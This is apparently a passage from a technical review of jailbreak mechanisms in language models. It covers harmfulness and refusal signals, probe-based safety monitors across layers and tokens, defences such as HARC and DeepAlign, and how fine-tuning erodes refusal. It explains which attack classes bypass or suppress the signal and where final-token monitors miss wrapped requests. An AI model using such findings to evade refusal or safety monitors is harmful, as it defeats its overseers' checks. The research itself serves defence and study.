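| Llama-3.1-8B | cosine 0.45 (63 degrees) | cosine 0.27 (74 degrees) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | cosine 0.42 (65 degrees) | cosine 0.69 (46 degrees) |

The two signals move apart with depth in Llama and together in Qwen.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) points to some behavioural evidence for the same idea. Models sometimes write a harmful answer and then add a safety disclaimer. According to the paper, the model detects the harm while writing, but the pressure to continue fluently keeps it from stopping. The disclaimer could also be a learned habit, so the measurements inside the model are stronger evidence.

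### Training the two signals to rise together

If some jailbreaks work by separating harmfulness from refusal, training the model to activate both together should make it harder to jailbreak. Chua and colleagues tested this with a fine-tuning method called HARC, short for harmfulness and refusal coupling. For each harmful request, it adds a penalty whenever either signal is too weak:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

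Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the hidden state at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between the hidden state at the template's last token and the refusal direction, and the target $m$ is 0.5. A request with persona framing, for example, might have a harmfulness value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.4, so training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless requests, the method penalises any positive value of either signal. It applies the same kind of penalty to the first 32 tokens of the answer.

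HARC also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its predictions on harmless ones close to the original model's. According to Chua and colleagues' description of the published model, the adapter adds about 1% to the number of trainable parameters.

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on four classes of attack and compared it with ordinary refusal training on the same data. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and they rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. They call this the attack success rate, although it isn't simply the share of attacks that worked.

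| Attack class | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Refusal training | HARC | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Code obfuscation | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |
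| Average | 0.430 | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.257 | 0.133 |

HARC reduced the average 4.67-fold in Llama and 4.75-fold in Qwen. Ordinary refusal training reduced it about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold, but made the models refuse many more harmless requests. After refusal training, Llama refused 24% of harmless XSTest prompts and Qwen refused 34%, compared with 3.5% and 2.6% under HARC.

A version of HARC without the coupling penalties gives a better estimate of what the coupling itself adds. On three of the attacks, this version averaged 0.233 in Llama and 0.400 in Qwen. Adding the penalties reduced these averages to 0.120 and 0.173, so coupling roughly halved what was left after the other parts of the training. This effect is substantial but much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

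It is less clear whether this confirms the diagnosis. The formula has separate terms for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can satisfy it by raising each signal independently, without making refusal depend on harmfulness. The ablations also don't test training along arbitrary directions, which would show whether the choice of harmfulness and refusal matters.

The results for automated rewriting are harder to reconcile with the diagnosis. Chua and colleagues found that coupling the signals only in the prompt worked better than coupling them only during the answer. If this attack suppresses harmfulness in the prompt, coupling there should do little, and coupling during the answer should work better. Without coupling, the score was 0.180 in Llama and 0.350 in Qwen. Coupling only in the prompt reduced it to 0.080 in both models, while coupling only during the answer reduced it to 0.110 in Llama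 and 0.210 in Qwen.

Code obfuscation fits the diagnosis better. Under this attack, the model has little harmfulness signal for HARC to strengthen, and the attack remained the most successful of the four, including in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, HARC lowered the other three attacks' scores to below 0.01 but reduced code obfuscation's score only from 0.688 to 0.242. In Qwen2.5-72B, code obfuscation still scored 0.438 with HARC.

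Anyone who controls the weights can also remove the protection easily. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the HARC-trained Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour, about as quickly as it undid ordinary refusal training.

In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from a similar diagnosis. They found that the model's internal directions for deciding to answer and for judging a request safe were nearly at right angles. They edited the weights to align the two, so that the decision to answer would depend on the judgement of safety. Across 12 models, this gave a combined score for handling harmful and harmless requests (F1) that was 11.45% higher than the best alternative. Together with HARC, this result suggests that strengthening the connection between judging harm and refusing is a useful defence, though it remains uncertain why particular jailbreaks succeed.

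### Whether one mechanism explains most jailbreaks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether successful jailbreaks share a recognisable feature. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts, which presumably include the unmodified requests. They then fitted probes on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed, not whether the request was harmful.

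When the training and test data covered the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on the omitted method. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% in four of the models, depending on the kind of probe. It was 74% to 79% in Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning.

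Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that a universal feature might exist which their probes didn't capture. But the methods varied greatly in how often they succeeded, so a probe could do well on familiar methods just by recognising which one the attacker used. It would then fail on a new method even if that method worked in the same way as the familiar ones. Accuracies below 50% may also reflect a misplaced threshold.

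Their result is therefore good evidence that no simple feature identifies every successful jailbreak, but weaker evidence against the possibility that successful jailbreaks all cause a loss of the harmfulness signal, which the researchers didn't measure.

Ball and colleagues found that steering with vectors from one type of jailbreak stopped many others. These jailbreaks could still work in different ways, because a vector that strongly promotes refusal would stop almost any jailbreak.

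Kumar and Ahuja try to explain each jailbreak separately. Their method, LOCA, starts with a successful jailbreak prompt and the plain version that the model refuses. It breaks the hidden states into many interpretable features, then repeatedly copies one feature at one token from the plain version into the jailbroken one, each time selecting the change expected to bring the model's prediction for the first token of its answer closest to the original refusal.

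In a Llama chat model, six such changes were enough on average to restore refusal, while earlier methods often failed after 20. This approach doesn't need to assume that jailbreaks share a mechanism, because the changes can differ between them. However, a different set of changes might restore refusal equally well, and the changes that restore it don't necessarily reverse the ones that made the jailbreak work.

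### Which account fits which attack

Some of the best evidence for suppression comes from multi-turn attacks, which approach a harmful request gradually through apparently innocent questions. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) examined five successful attacks in detail, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it that other researchers had trained to resist single-turn attacks.

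One experiment kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model saw. With more turns included, a probe classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and the largest drop usually came when the first turn was added. Since the answer was the same each time, its wording can't explain the change. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly the same result, so the effect comes from the earlier content rather than from its division into turns.

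In these attacks, the harmfulness signal can be weak even while the model is answering, unlike in the attacks that Chua and colleagues studied. But Bullwinkel and colleagues fitted their probes only on single-turn examples, so the low readings could mean either that the model represents the answer as harmless or that the signal takes a different form in longer conversations, one the probes don't detect.

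Prefilling is the clearest case of bypass, because the attacker's added text comes after the request and can't affect its hidden states. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, which tested models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the requests that the models answered had average probe scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 means harmful.

Prefilling seems to outweigh the harmfulness signal without eliminating its influence. When a weaker opening was used, a small model refused 41 of 70 requests, and the probe's score predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72.

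Requests in unusual writing systems fit neither account very well. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested ten models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on harmful requests in altered scripts. Writing Arabic requests in Latin letters, for example, lowered the average refusal rate from 93% to 25%. Most of the lost refusals became off-topic text, and only 1% of all 12,000 responses in the study contained specific harmful content.

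The models could often identify what the requests meant. Qwen3-4B chose the correct meaning of an altered Arabic request from four options 78.5% of the time, but it refused only 5% of the requests. Asking models to decode the request before answering raised the refusal rate in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Bin Safi did not measure the harmfulness signal, but these results suggest that a model may fail to decode the request during ordinary generation. It would then have little harmful meaning to represent, and its answer would contain little harmful content.

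The evidence supports a different account for different classes of attack, with varying confidence:

| Attack class | Best-fitting account | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Bypass | Very strong, because the attack cannot change the signal at the request |
| Persona framing and role-play | Bypass | Fairly strong, with matched harmless requests in the same framing |
| Persuasion | Probably bypass | Limited; mainly Latent Guard's results on Qwen2 |
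| Gradual multi-turn attacks | Suppression, including during the answer | Moderate; five conversations and two versions of one model |
| Code obfuscation | Suppression in the prompt | Moderate; the same pattern in two models, without harmless code prompts for comparison |
| Automated rewriting | Possibly suppression | Weak; the request itself changes, and the results for Qwen are inconsistent |
| Altered scripts | Neither | Moderate for the failure to use the meaning, with no direct measurement of the signal |

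## Where the signal appears across layers and tokens

A monitor can still detect a harmful request when a jailbreak bypasses the harmfulness signal without suppressing it, but only if it reads a layer and token where the signal remains. Published depth profiles differ on which layers those are, mostly because they measure different things. For jailbreak prompts, which token the monitor reads seems to matter more than which layer.

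### The 2024 account

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues described refusal as developing in three steps. Simple classifiers could separate malicious requests from ordinary ones in the early layers, even in base models. Refusal training linked this distinction to something like a negative emotional tone in the middle layers, and the late layers turned that tone into the first words of a refusal. Jailbreak prompts left the early distinction intact but disrupted its link to that tone in the middle layers.

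The last step fits what He and colleagues saw in Llama-2-7B, where the logit lens produced refusal words from around layer 18 of 32. The early step is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues' classifiers did well on familiar datasets even at the first layer, so high accuracy in early layers may reflect vocabulary and format more than harm.

### Newer depth profiles

#### Rising profiles

Zhang and colleagues built NeuroBreak, a visual tool for diagnosing jailbreaks. Its probes became more accurate in deeper layers, rising from 76% to 93%, but it isn't clear that they detect harmfulness. The data come from attacks on harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the two classes differ when they describe the probe. If the labels record whether each attack worked, the probes predict the model's behaviour, which should be easier in layers closer to the output.

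One of the tool's test users, a security researcher, compared successful and failed attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their harmfulness scores were similar in the early layers and separated in the middle, where he identified layer 11 of 32 as the critical point. He then disabled neurons in every layer if they pushed the hidden states away from the harmful side, which cut the share of attacks the model resisted from 0.6 to 0.2. Disabling neurons that pushed towards the harmful side also lowered the share, to 0.5, although the same change in layer 32 alone had moved the scores in the safe direction. So a layer's harmfulness score is a poor guide to how that layer affects the answer.

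*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports a steadier rise. Its measure is the cosine between the hidden state of the prompt's last token and a harm direction fitted at each layer by linear discriminant analysis. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine for harmful prompts stays near zero for about eight layers, climbs through the middle layers and ends at roughly 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it stays near zero on average. Individual prompts are less regular, with the cosine rising in 83% of layer-to-layer steps for jailbreak prompts and 49% for harmless prompts.

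The study also classified prompts using only some of the layers. Its measure is F1, which rewards both catching the members of a class and avoiding false matches, averaged here over harmful and harmless prompts:

| Layers used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
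| All layers, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

Most of the improvement comes between the early and middle thirds. The late third adds less than a point in two models and does worse than the middle third in Mistral, so the rising cosine overstates how much easier the prompts become to classify. Random directions also score surprisingly high, only about three points below the early layers, which suggests that the classifier can get much of its accuracy from general differences between the prompts.

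The signal appears at different layers for different types of harm. In the Llama model, prompts about violence crossed the study's threshold at layer 9 on average, and prompts about social stereotypes at layer 19. Jailbreak prompts crossed it at layer 7, and plain harmful requests at layer 14. The study attributes the steady rise for jailbreaks to intent that is hidden at first and emerges gradually, but a gradual emergence should make them cross later. The early crossing is easier to explain if the directions partly detect the elaborate wording of jailbreaks.

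An intervention gives better evidence that the middle layers matter. The study took 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refused and removed the harm direction from the hidden states at a single layer:

| Layer where the direction was removed | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer of steepest rise, typically 14 to 18 | 61.0% | 58.5% |
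| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

This fits the 2024 account, in which the middle layers connect harm to refusal. The effect at layer 30 may be small because the model has already converted the signal into a push towards refusal words along some other direction, so the small effect doesn't show that the signal has gone by then.

#### Profiles that weaken near the end

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, found the clearest separation between about 50% and 85% of the way through the model. They applied the logit lens at every token of the prompt and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution over next tokens:

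$$H_t^{(l)} = -\sum_{v} p_t^{(l)}(v)\,\log p_t^{(l)}(v)$$

Here $p_t^{(l)}(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary token $v$ at position $t$ and layer $l$. Entropy is low when one token gets nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

They then measured whether entropy tends to rise or fall over the prompt. One of their measures, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of all token pairs in which the later token has higher entropy, minus the share in which it has lower entropy. If four tokens have entropies of 5, 4, 2 and 3, entropy rises in one of the six pairs and falls in five, so $\tau$ is −0.67.

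At about 69% depth, $\tau$ separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. By the last layer, the AUROC had fallen sharply in Gemma-7B, from 0.796 to 0.458. It fell less in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.798 to 0.718, and barely changed in Qwen3-8B, from 0.752 to 0.743.

There are three reasons to doubt that this shows how the harmfulness signal varies across layers and tokens. Although the paper refers to jailbreaks, its harmful prompts were plain requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The Llama and Gemma models were base models without refusal training. Entropy fell over the course of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma, so the researchers had to choose the direction separately for each model.

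One test compared harmful prompts with the harmless half of JailbreakBench, whose prompts resemble its harmful ones in style. The best measure in Llama and Qwen had reached an average AUROC of 0.941 against ordinary prompts. In this test it fell to about 0.35 in both models, which means it ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones more often than not. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether its meaning is harmful.

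A late drop specific to jailbreaks comes from a forum post by Hoffend (2025), a student who tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 300 sets of three prompts. Each set has a base prompt, a harmful variant and a paraphrase of the base. At each of the 80 layers, Hoffend computed

$$S_l = d_l(\text{base}, \text{variant}) - d_l(\text{base}, \text{paraphrase})$$

where $d_l$ is the cosine distance between two hidden states. A large $S_l$ means that the variant differs from the base by more than a change of wording would explain. For ordinary harmful variants, it grew until layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6% to 13%. For 60 jailbreak variants, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

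Hoffend suggests that late layers might override the model's recognition of the attack, but says the prompts' unusual structure could also explain the drop. Harmless prompts in jailbreak formatting would help distinguish these two explanations, but the post includes none.

The post's example of a jailbreak set pairs the base prompt "How do I break into a car?" with the same question after a fake system message. If the other sets follow this pattern, $S_l$ measures the effect of the wrapper, and a late drop means that the wrapped and unwrapped requests become more alike. We would expect such a drop if the model detected the harmful request despite the wrapper and was about to refuse both prompts. Hoffend designed the measure for pairs of prompts that get the same response, so the drop isn't evidence about successful jailbreaks in particular.

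#### A comparison across nine models

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, found no large drop in the late layers and little information in the rise itself. They fitted a probe at every layer of nine chat models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, using the prompt's final token and seven safety benchmarks. Probes on the last layer had an average AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer, chosen on separate validation data. The difference was at most 0.015 in any model. On the three hardest benchmarks, the last layer did slightly better than the chosen layer in two Llama models.

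They also tested whether changes from layer to layer help identify unsafe prompts. Features describing a prompt's position relative to the boundary scored 0.954, those describing only its movement scored 0.900, and the two sets combined scored 0.955, so movement added almost nothing to position. Harmful prompts are recognisable mainly because they stay on the harmful side of the boundary over many layers.

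### Why the profiles disagree

The five studies differ in what they measure as well as in their results:

| Study | Measure at each layer | Prompts | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (NeuroBreak) | Probe accuracy | Attacks on harmful requests | Rises from 76% to 93% |
| *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* | Cosine with a newly fitted direction | Plain requests and jailbreaks | Rises from about layer 8 |
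| Nikolenko and colleagues | Trend in entropy over the prompt | Plain requests | Clearest at 50–85% depth |
| Hoffend | Distance between paired prompts | Jailbreak wrappers | Peaks at layer 66 of 80, then halves |
| Sim and Park | Probe AUROC | Seven mixed benchmarks | Last layer nearly as good as the best |

A distance or projection can grow while the groups become no easier to separate. Suppose harmful and harmless scores differ by 1 on average at layer 10, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group, and by 4 at layer 30, with a standard deviation of 1. The gap has quadrupled, but $d'$ is 4 at both layers, and a probe fitted at either would do equally well. The choice of measure also mattered in the entropy study. Average entropy separated the prompts best at the final layer, while the trend in entropy was weaker there, even though both came from the same hidden states.

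The profile across layers also depends on which token is measured. At the end of the chat template, late layers are computing the first word of the answer, and Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states there cluster mainly by whether the model refuses. A late rise in the signal for plain harmful requests may therefore partly reflect the coming refusal. A jailbreak that prevents the refusal could then cause a late drop at this token without affecting the harmfulness signal at the request itself.

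Sim and Park's comparison deserves the most weight, because it covers the most models and uses the same kind of probe at every layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports a consistent result, with the final layer alone coming within 0.8 F1 points of the best single layer in three models. Harmful and harmless prompts from familiar datasets therefore seem to become separable by the middle layers and stay separable through the final layer. The evidence that separability generally drops in late layers is weak, because the entropy measure fails on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and Hoffend's result comes from one model and lacks the control needed to interpret it.

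Most of this evidence comes from prompts that models would refuse or from datasets that mix many kinds of prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play results are more informative about successful jailbreaks. In the same late layers, most of the signal remained at the request but little remained just before the answer, so a monitor reading those layers at the later position would have missed most of it.

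### The request's own tokens

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tests how surrounding a request with a jailbreak affects a probe at the prompt's final token. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system that activates a separate refusal stage only if its probe flags the prompt. If the probe misses a harmful request, the model answers it.

Doda used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and probes trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The test took harmful requests that the probes had not seen and presented them both plainly and inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench:

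| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The plain and wrapped conditions use the same requests, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the drop. The probes also caught at least 96% of the plain requests in two other harmful datasets. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but the probes already flag a quarter to a third of the harmless XSTest prompts.

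A bigger probe doesn't reliably help either. These probes first compress the hidden state to 64 numbers. When Doda raised this to 1,024, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3.

Doda then compared the missed jailbreaks with plain harmless prompts. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the difference between them lies in directions that can affect the probe's score, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would have about 1.6% of its squared length in 64 of those dimensions, so the probes are nearly insensitive to what distinguishes the missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Some of this insensitivity is desirable because the difference includes the effect of role-play and other framing, which a harmfulness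 probe should not respond to.

#### High scores earlier in the prompt

Doda applied the same probe to every token of the missed prompts to test whether it would have detected the request at an earlier token. This required finding the original request inside the jailbreak by matching its tokens, which worked for 279 of the 696 misses. In all 279, the probe's score exceeded the threshold of 0.5 somewhere within the request. The highest score within the request averaged 0.95 to 1.00, depending on the model, while the score at the final token averaged only 0.12 to 0.17.

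This is weaker evidence than it looks that the signal is present at the request and missing at the end, because the highest score over a stretch of text is a lenient measure. If each of 20 harmless tokens had an independent 20% chance of exceeding the threshold, at least one would do so 99% of the time.

In Doda's check, flagging a prompt whenever any token exceeded the threshold caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the XSTest prompts had an average highest score of 0.998, the same as the located harmful requests. The probe learned only from final tokens, so its scores on other tokens may have little to do with harm.

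The perfect detection rate at the request is therefore not enough to show that the model still represents the request as harmful. A better test would place harmless requests in the same templates and compare the scores at one fixed token, preferably with a probe fitted for that position. Zhao and colleagues came closer to this by measuring at the request's last token, and they also found a surviving signal for some jailbreaks. The other 417 misses remain untested and may include prompts in which the template altered the request's text.

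### Scoring the whole prompt

Doda also tried a method that uses the sequence of hidden states over the user's text instead of the highest score. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on equal numbers of plain harmful and harmless prompts and collect the hidden state of every token. Reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis.
2. Fit a hidden Markov model to the harmful sequences and another to the harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the product of a few unobserved states. Here there are two, each with its own typical values and spread for the 64 numbers, along with probabilities of staying in a state or switching to the other.
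3. For a new prompt, calculate how probable its sequence is under each Markov model. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities, divided by the number of tokens $T$:

$$s(z_{1:T}) = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\Big]$$

4. Flag the prompt if its score exceeds a threshold chosen for accuracy on the plain training prompts. No jailbreak or XSTest prompts influence this choice.

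In the formula, $z_{1:T}$ is the sequence of reduced hidden states. If a 50-token prompt has a log-probability of −4,000 under the harmful model and −4,050 under the harmless one, its score is 1, which favors the harmful model. Dividing by the length keeps a long prompt from getting an extreme score just because it has more tokens. A single unusual token also affects this average less than it would affect a maximum over tokens.

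The method recovered most of the jailbreaks that the final-token probes had missed, and it flagged fewer harmless prompts:

| Model | Misses recovered | All jailbreaks flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 of 250 (94.4%) | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 106 of 118 (89.8%) | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 310 of 328 (94.5%) | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The hidden states of the whole prompt thus contain information that separates these jailbreaks from XSTest prompts, and a method trained only on plain requests can use it. It is less certain that this information is about harm, because XSTest prompts are mostly short, direct questions, while jailbreak templates surround the request with instructions and stories. The method might flag a harmless request in the same template just as readily as a harmful one. Doda found only weak to moderate correlations between length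 and score within each set of prompts, but length or style could still contribute to the difference between the sets.

It is also unclear how much token order contributes. With two states per model, order affects the score only through the probability of switching between states. Averaging a simpler score over all the tokens might work almost as well, but Doda did not report that comparison. He presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

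The final token may contain more information about harmfulness than Doda's probes could use. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset that includes jailbreak prompts, and got its best results at the last token. On Llama-3.1-8B, F1 was 86.3 at the last token, 84.1 with the average over all tokens and 80.6 at the first token. On WildJailbreak, a separate set of jailbreak-style prompts, the last-token method reached 95.8, and it reached 93.1 on 412 prompts chosen to differ from the training data.

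The comparison is rough because the two studies use different prompts and measures, but it suggests that a jailbreak often changes the form of the information at the final token without removing all of it. Text after the request weakens detection at that token. Appending 50 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts lowered F1 from 86.3 to 85.0, and appending 200 lowered it to 81.5.

### The answer's own tokens

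Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, report that in open-weight models with standard refusal training, the hidden states of a harmful answer become harder to separate from those of harmless answers as the answer gets longer. One might expect the reverse, because the harmful instructions in an answer are often easier to recognise than a disguised request for them.

They link this to how readily models continue a harmful answer once it has begun. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct harmful requests with ready-made harmful answers and measured the probability the model assigned to each token of the answer. The first token was by far the least probable. The chat model assigned the second through eighth tokens about the same probability as its base model did, and sometimes a higher one, which suggests that refusal training had mainly discouraged the opening. Prefilling exploits this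 weakness, which matches Qi and colleagues' account of shallow safety alignment.

A model can have a strong harmfulness signal and still continue, so the ease of continuing doesn't show that the signal has faded. The separability result is more direct evidence, but it seems to conflict with Chua and colleagues' work on HARC, which found that two of three attack classes produced strong harmfulness signals during the answer.

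The two results may be compatible. Chua and colleagues measured each attack's signal at its peak near the start of the answer, so it would still look strong even if it faded later. A weaker separation later in the answer would make sense if the hidden states increasingly reflect local details that harmful and harmless instructions share, such as the grammar of the next sentence. Earlier conversation also matters. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' multi-turn attacks, a probe classified the same harmful answer as less harmful when more of the earlier conversation was included.

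Further training can teach a model to change course after it has begun a harmful answer. In DeepAlign, Zhang and colleagues joined the beginning of a harmful answer to a safe continuation and trained the model's hidden states around the join to move towards those of a safe conversation. They trained layers 21 to 30 of 32, partly because jailbreak and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart in earlier layers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the training cut the success rate of an attack that hides requests in code from 89.8% to 0%, and of an attack that optimises long prompts from 94.6% to 6.0%. Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful fell slightly, from 11.9% to 10.1%. The training may have strengthened the signal, its connection to the output, or both.

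## What fine-tuning does to the harmfulness signal

A jailbreak prompt affects a model only while it is in the conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could permanently remove the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The refusal rate can't show whether the model has lost this distinction or still makes it but refuses less often. The evidence favours the second explanation for both benign and harmful fine-tuning, though it is more complete for benign fine-tuning.

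### 138 benign fine-tunes

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight aligned chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including one mixture-of-experts model, on five ordinary datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions with answers, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Most runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples, and using three random seeds for each model and dataset gave 120 fine-tuned models. Another 18 came from training all the weights of two models on the three instruction datasets.

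Two language models judged the answers to 288 harmful requests, and no human checked their judgments. They agreed on 98.7% of the answers from the LoRA models and 93.3% of those from the fully fine-tuned ones. Cao and colleagues say that a fine-tune "weakened refusal" if the model answered at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. By this standard, 84 of the 138 fine-tunes weakened refusal.

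The instruction datasets weakened refusal the most. Alpaca weakened it in all 21 LoRA fine-tunes of the seven other models, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points. The maths and medical datasets mostly left refusal unchanged, but GSM8K raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning had the largest effect, with the resulting models answering 41% to 84% of the harmful requests. Runs on the same model and data with different random seeds differed by up to 26 points. Cao and colleagues therefore grouped the models by how refusal changed, not by dataset.

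They then applied the aligned models' probes, without retraining, to all 138 fine-tuned models. At the request's last token, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.9987 on every model, and at least 97.7% of requests were still on the correct side of the old threshold. This includes a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. Retention, the ratio of the fine-tuned model's $d'$ to the aligned model's, was between 0.97 and 1.13 and did not fall as harmful compliance rose.

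In the fine-tunes that weakened refusal, the hidden states at this token moved by a median of 0.54 times, and at most 1.5 times, the distance between the average harmful and average harmless request. This movement left the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the probe's direction intact.

At the template's last token, the fine-tunes that weakened refusal retained a median of only 0.38 of the harmfulness signal, compared with 0.87 for the others. The old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, but at most 3% at the request's last token. It never flagged a harmless request at the template's last token, because the harmless scores stayed where they were and only the harmful ones moved towards them. The gap between the two averages shrank to about 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of about 1.3. Dividing 0.53 by 1.3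 gives 0.41, close to the measured retention.

The probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at this token, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. Most of the missed requests were therefore still distinguishable from harmless ones, but their scores had dropped below the threshold.

### The bank-robbery request and others like it

One test request is for instructions on how to rob a bank. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses it. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model begins a numbered plan for the robbery, but after the same amount of training on GSM8K instead, it still refuses.

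To compare these models, Cao and colleagues scaled the scores so that the aligned model's average was 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the bank-robbery request scored 1.02 before fine-tuning, 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 1.01 after fine-tuning on GSM8K. At the request's last token, its score was still on the harmful side in all three models.

Three other requests show that the score at the template's last token doesn't determine the answer. These are the scores before and after fine-tuning the same Llama model on Alpaca:

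| Request | Request's last token | Template's last token | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| List tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complies |
| Show people how to steal personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Stock refusal |
| Explain how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Declines with a warning |

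The request about bacteria lost most of its score, but the model still declined it.

Across many requests, in the fine-tunes that weakened refusal, the requests that the models answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests scored 0.95, about the same as the refused ones. The aligned model's scores at the template's last token poorly predicted which requests the fine-tuned model would answer, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.68. So the answered requests were not mainly ones that had been borderline before fine-tuning.

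The same relationship holds across models. Within each of the eight models, every fine-tune that weakened refusal retained less of the harmfulness signal at the template's last token than every fine-tune that did not. Across all 138 fine-tunes, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87. But the same level of retention can mean different things in different models. Fine-tunes of Qwen3-32B that weakened refusal retained 0.57 to 0.76, whereas some fine-tunes of Gemma-3-12B retained only 0.42 to 0.50 even though they raised harmful compliance by at most 8 points.

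### Controls for the probe and the requests

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurements with other probes and other requests. The table gives median retention, with the fine-tunes that weakened refusal listed before those that kept it:

| Measurement | Request's last token: weakened / kept | Template's last token: weakened / kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
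| Refit linear probe | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
| Pairs with equal word counts | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.41 / 0.87 |
| XSTest prompts | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| Probe for request length | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.72 |

Like the refit probe, the nonlinear one recovers only part of the separation at the template's last token.

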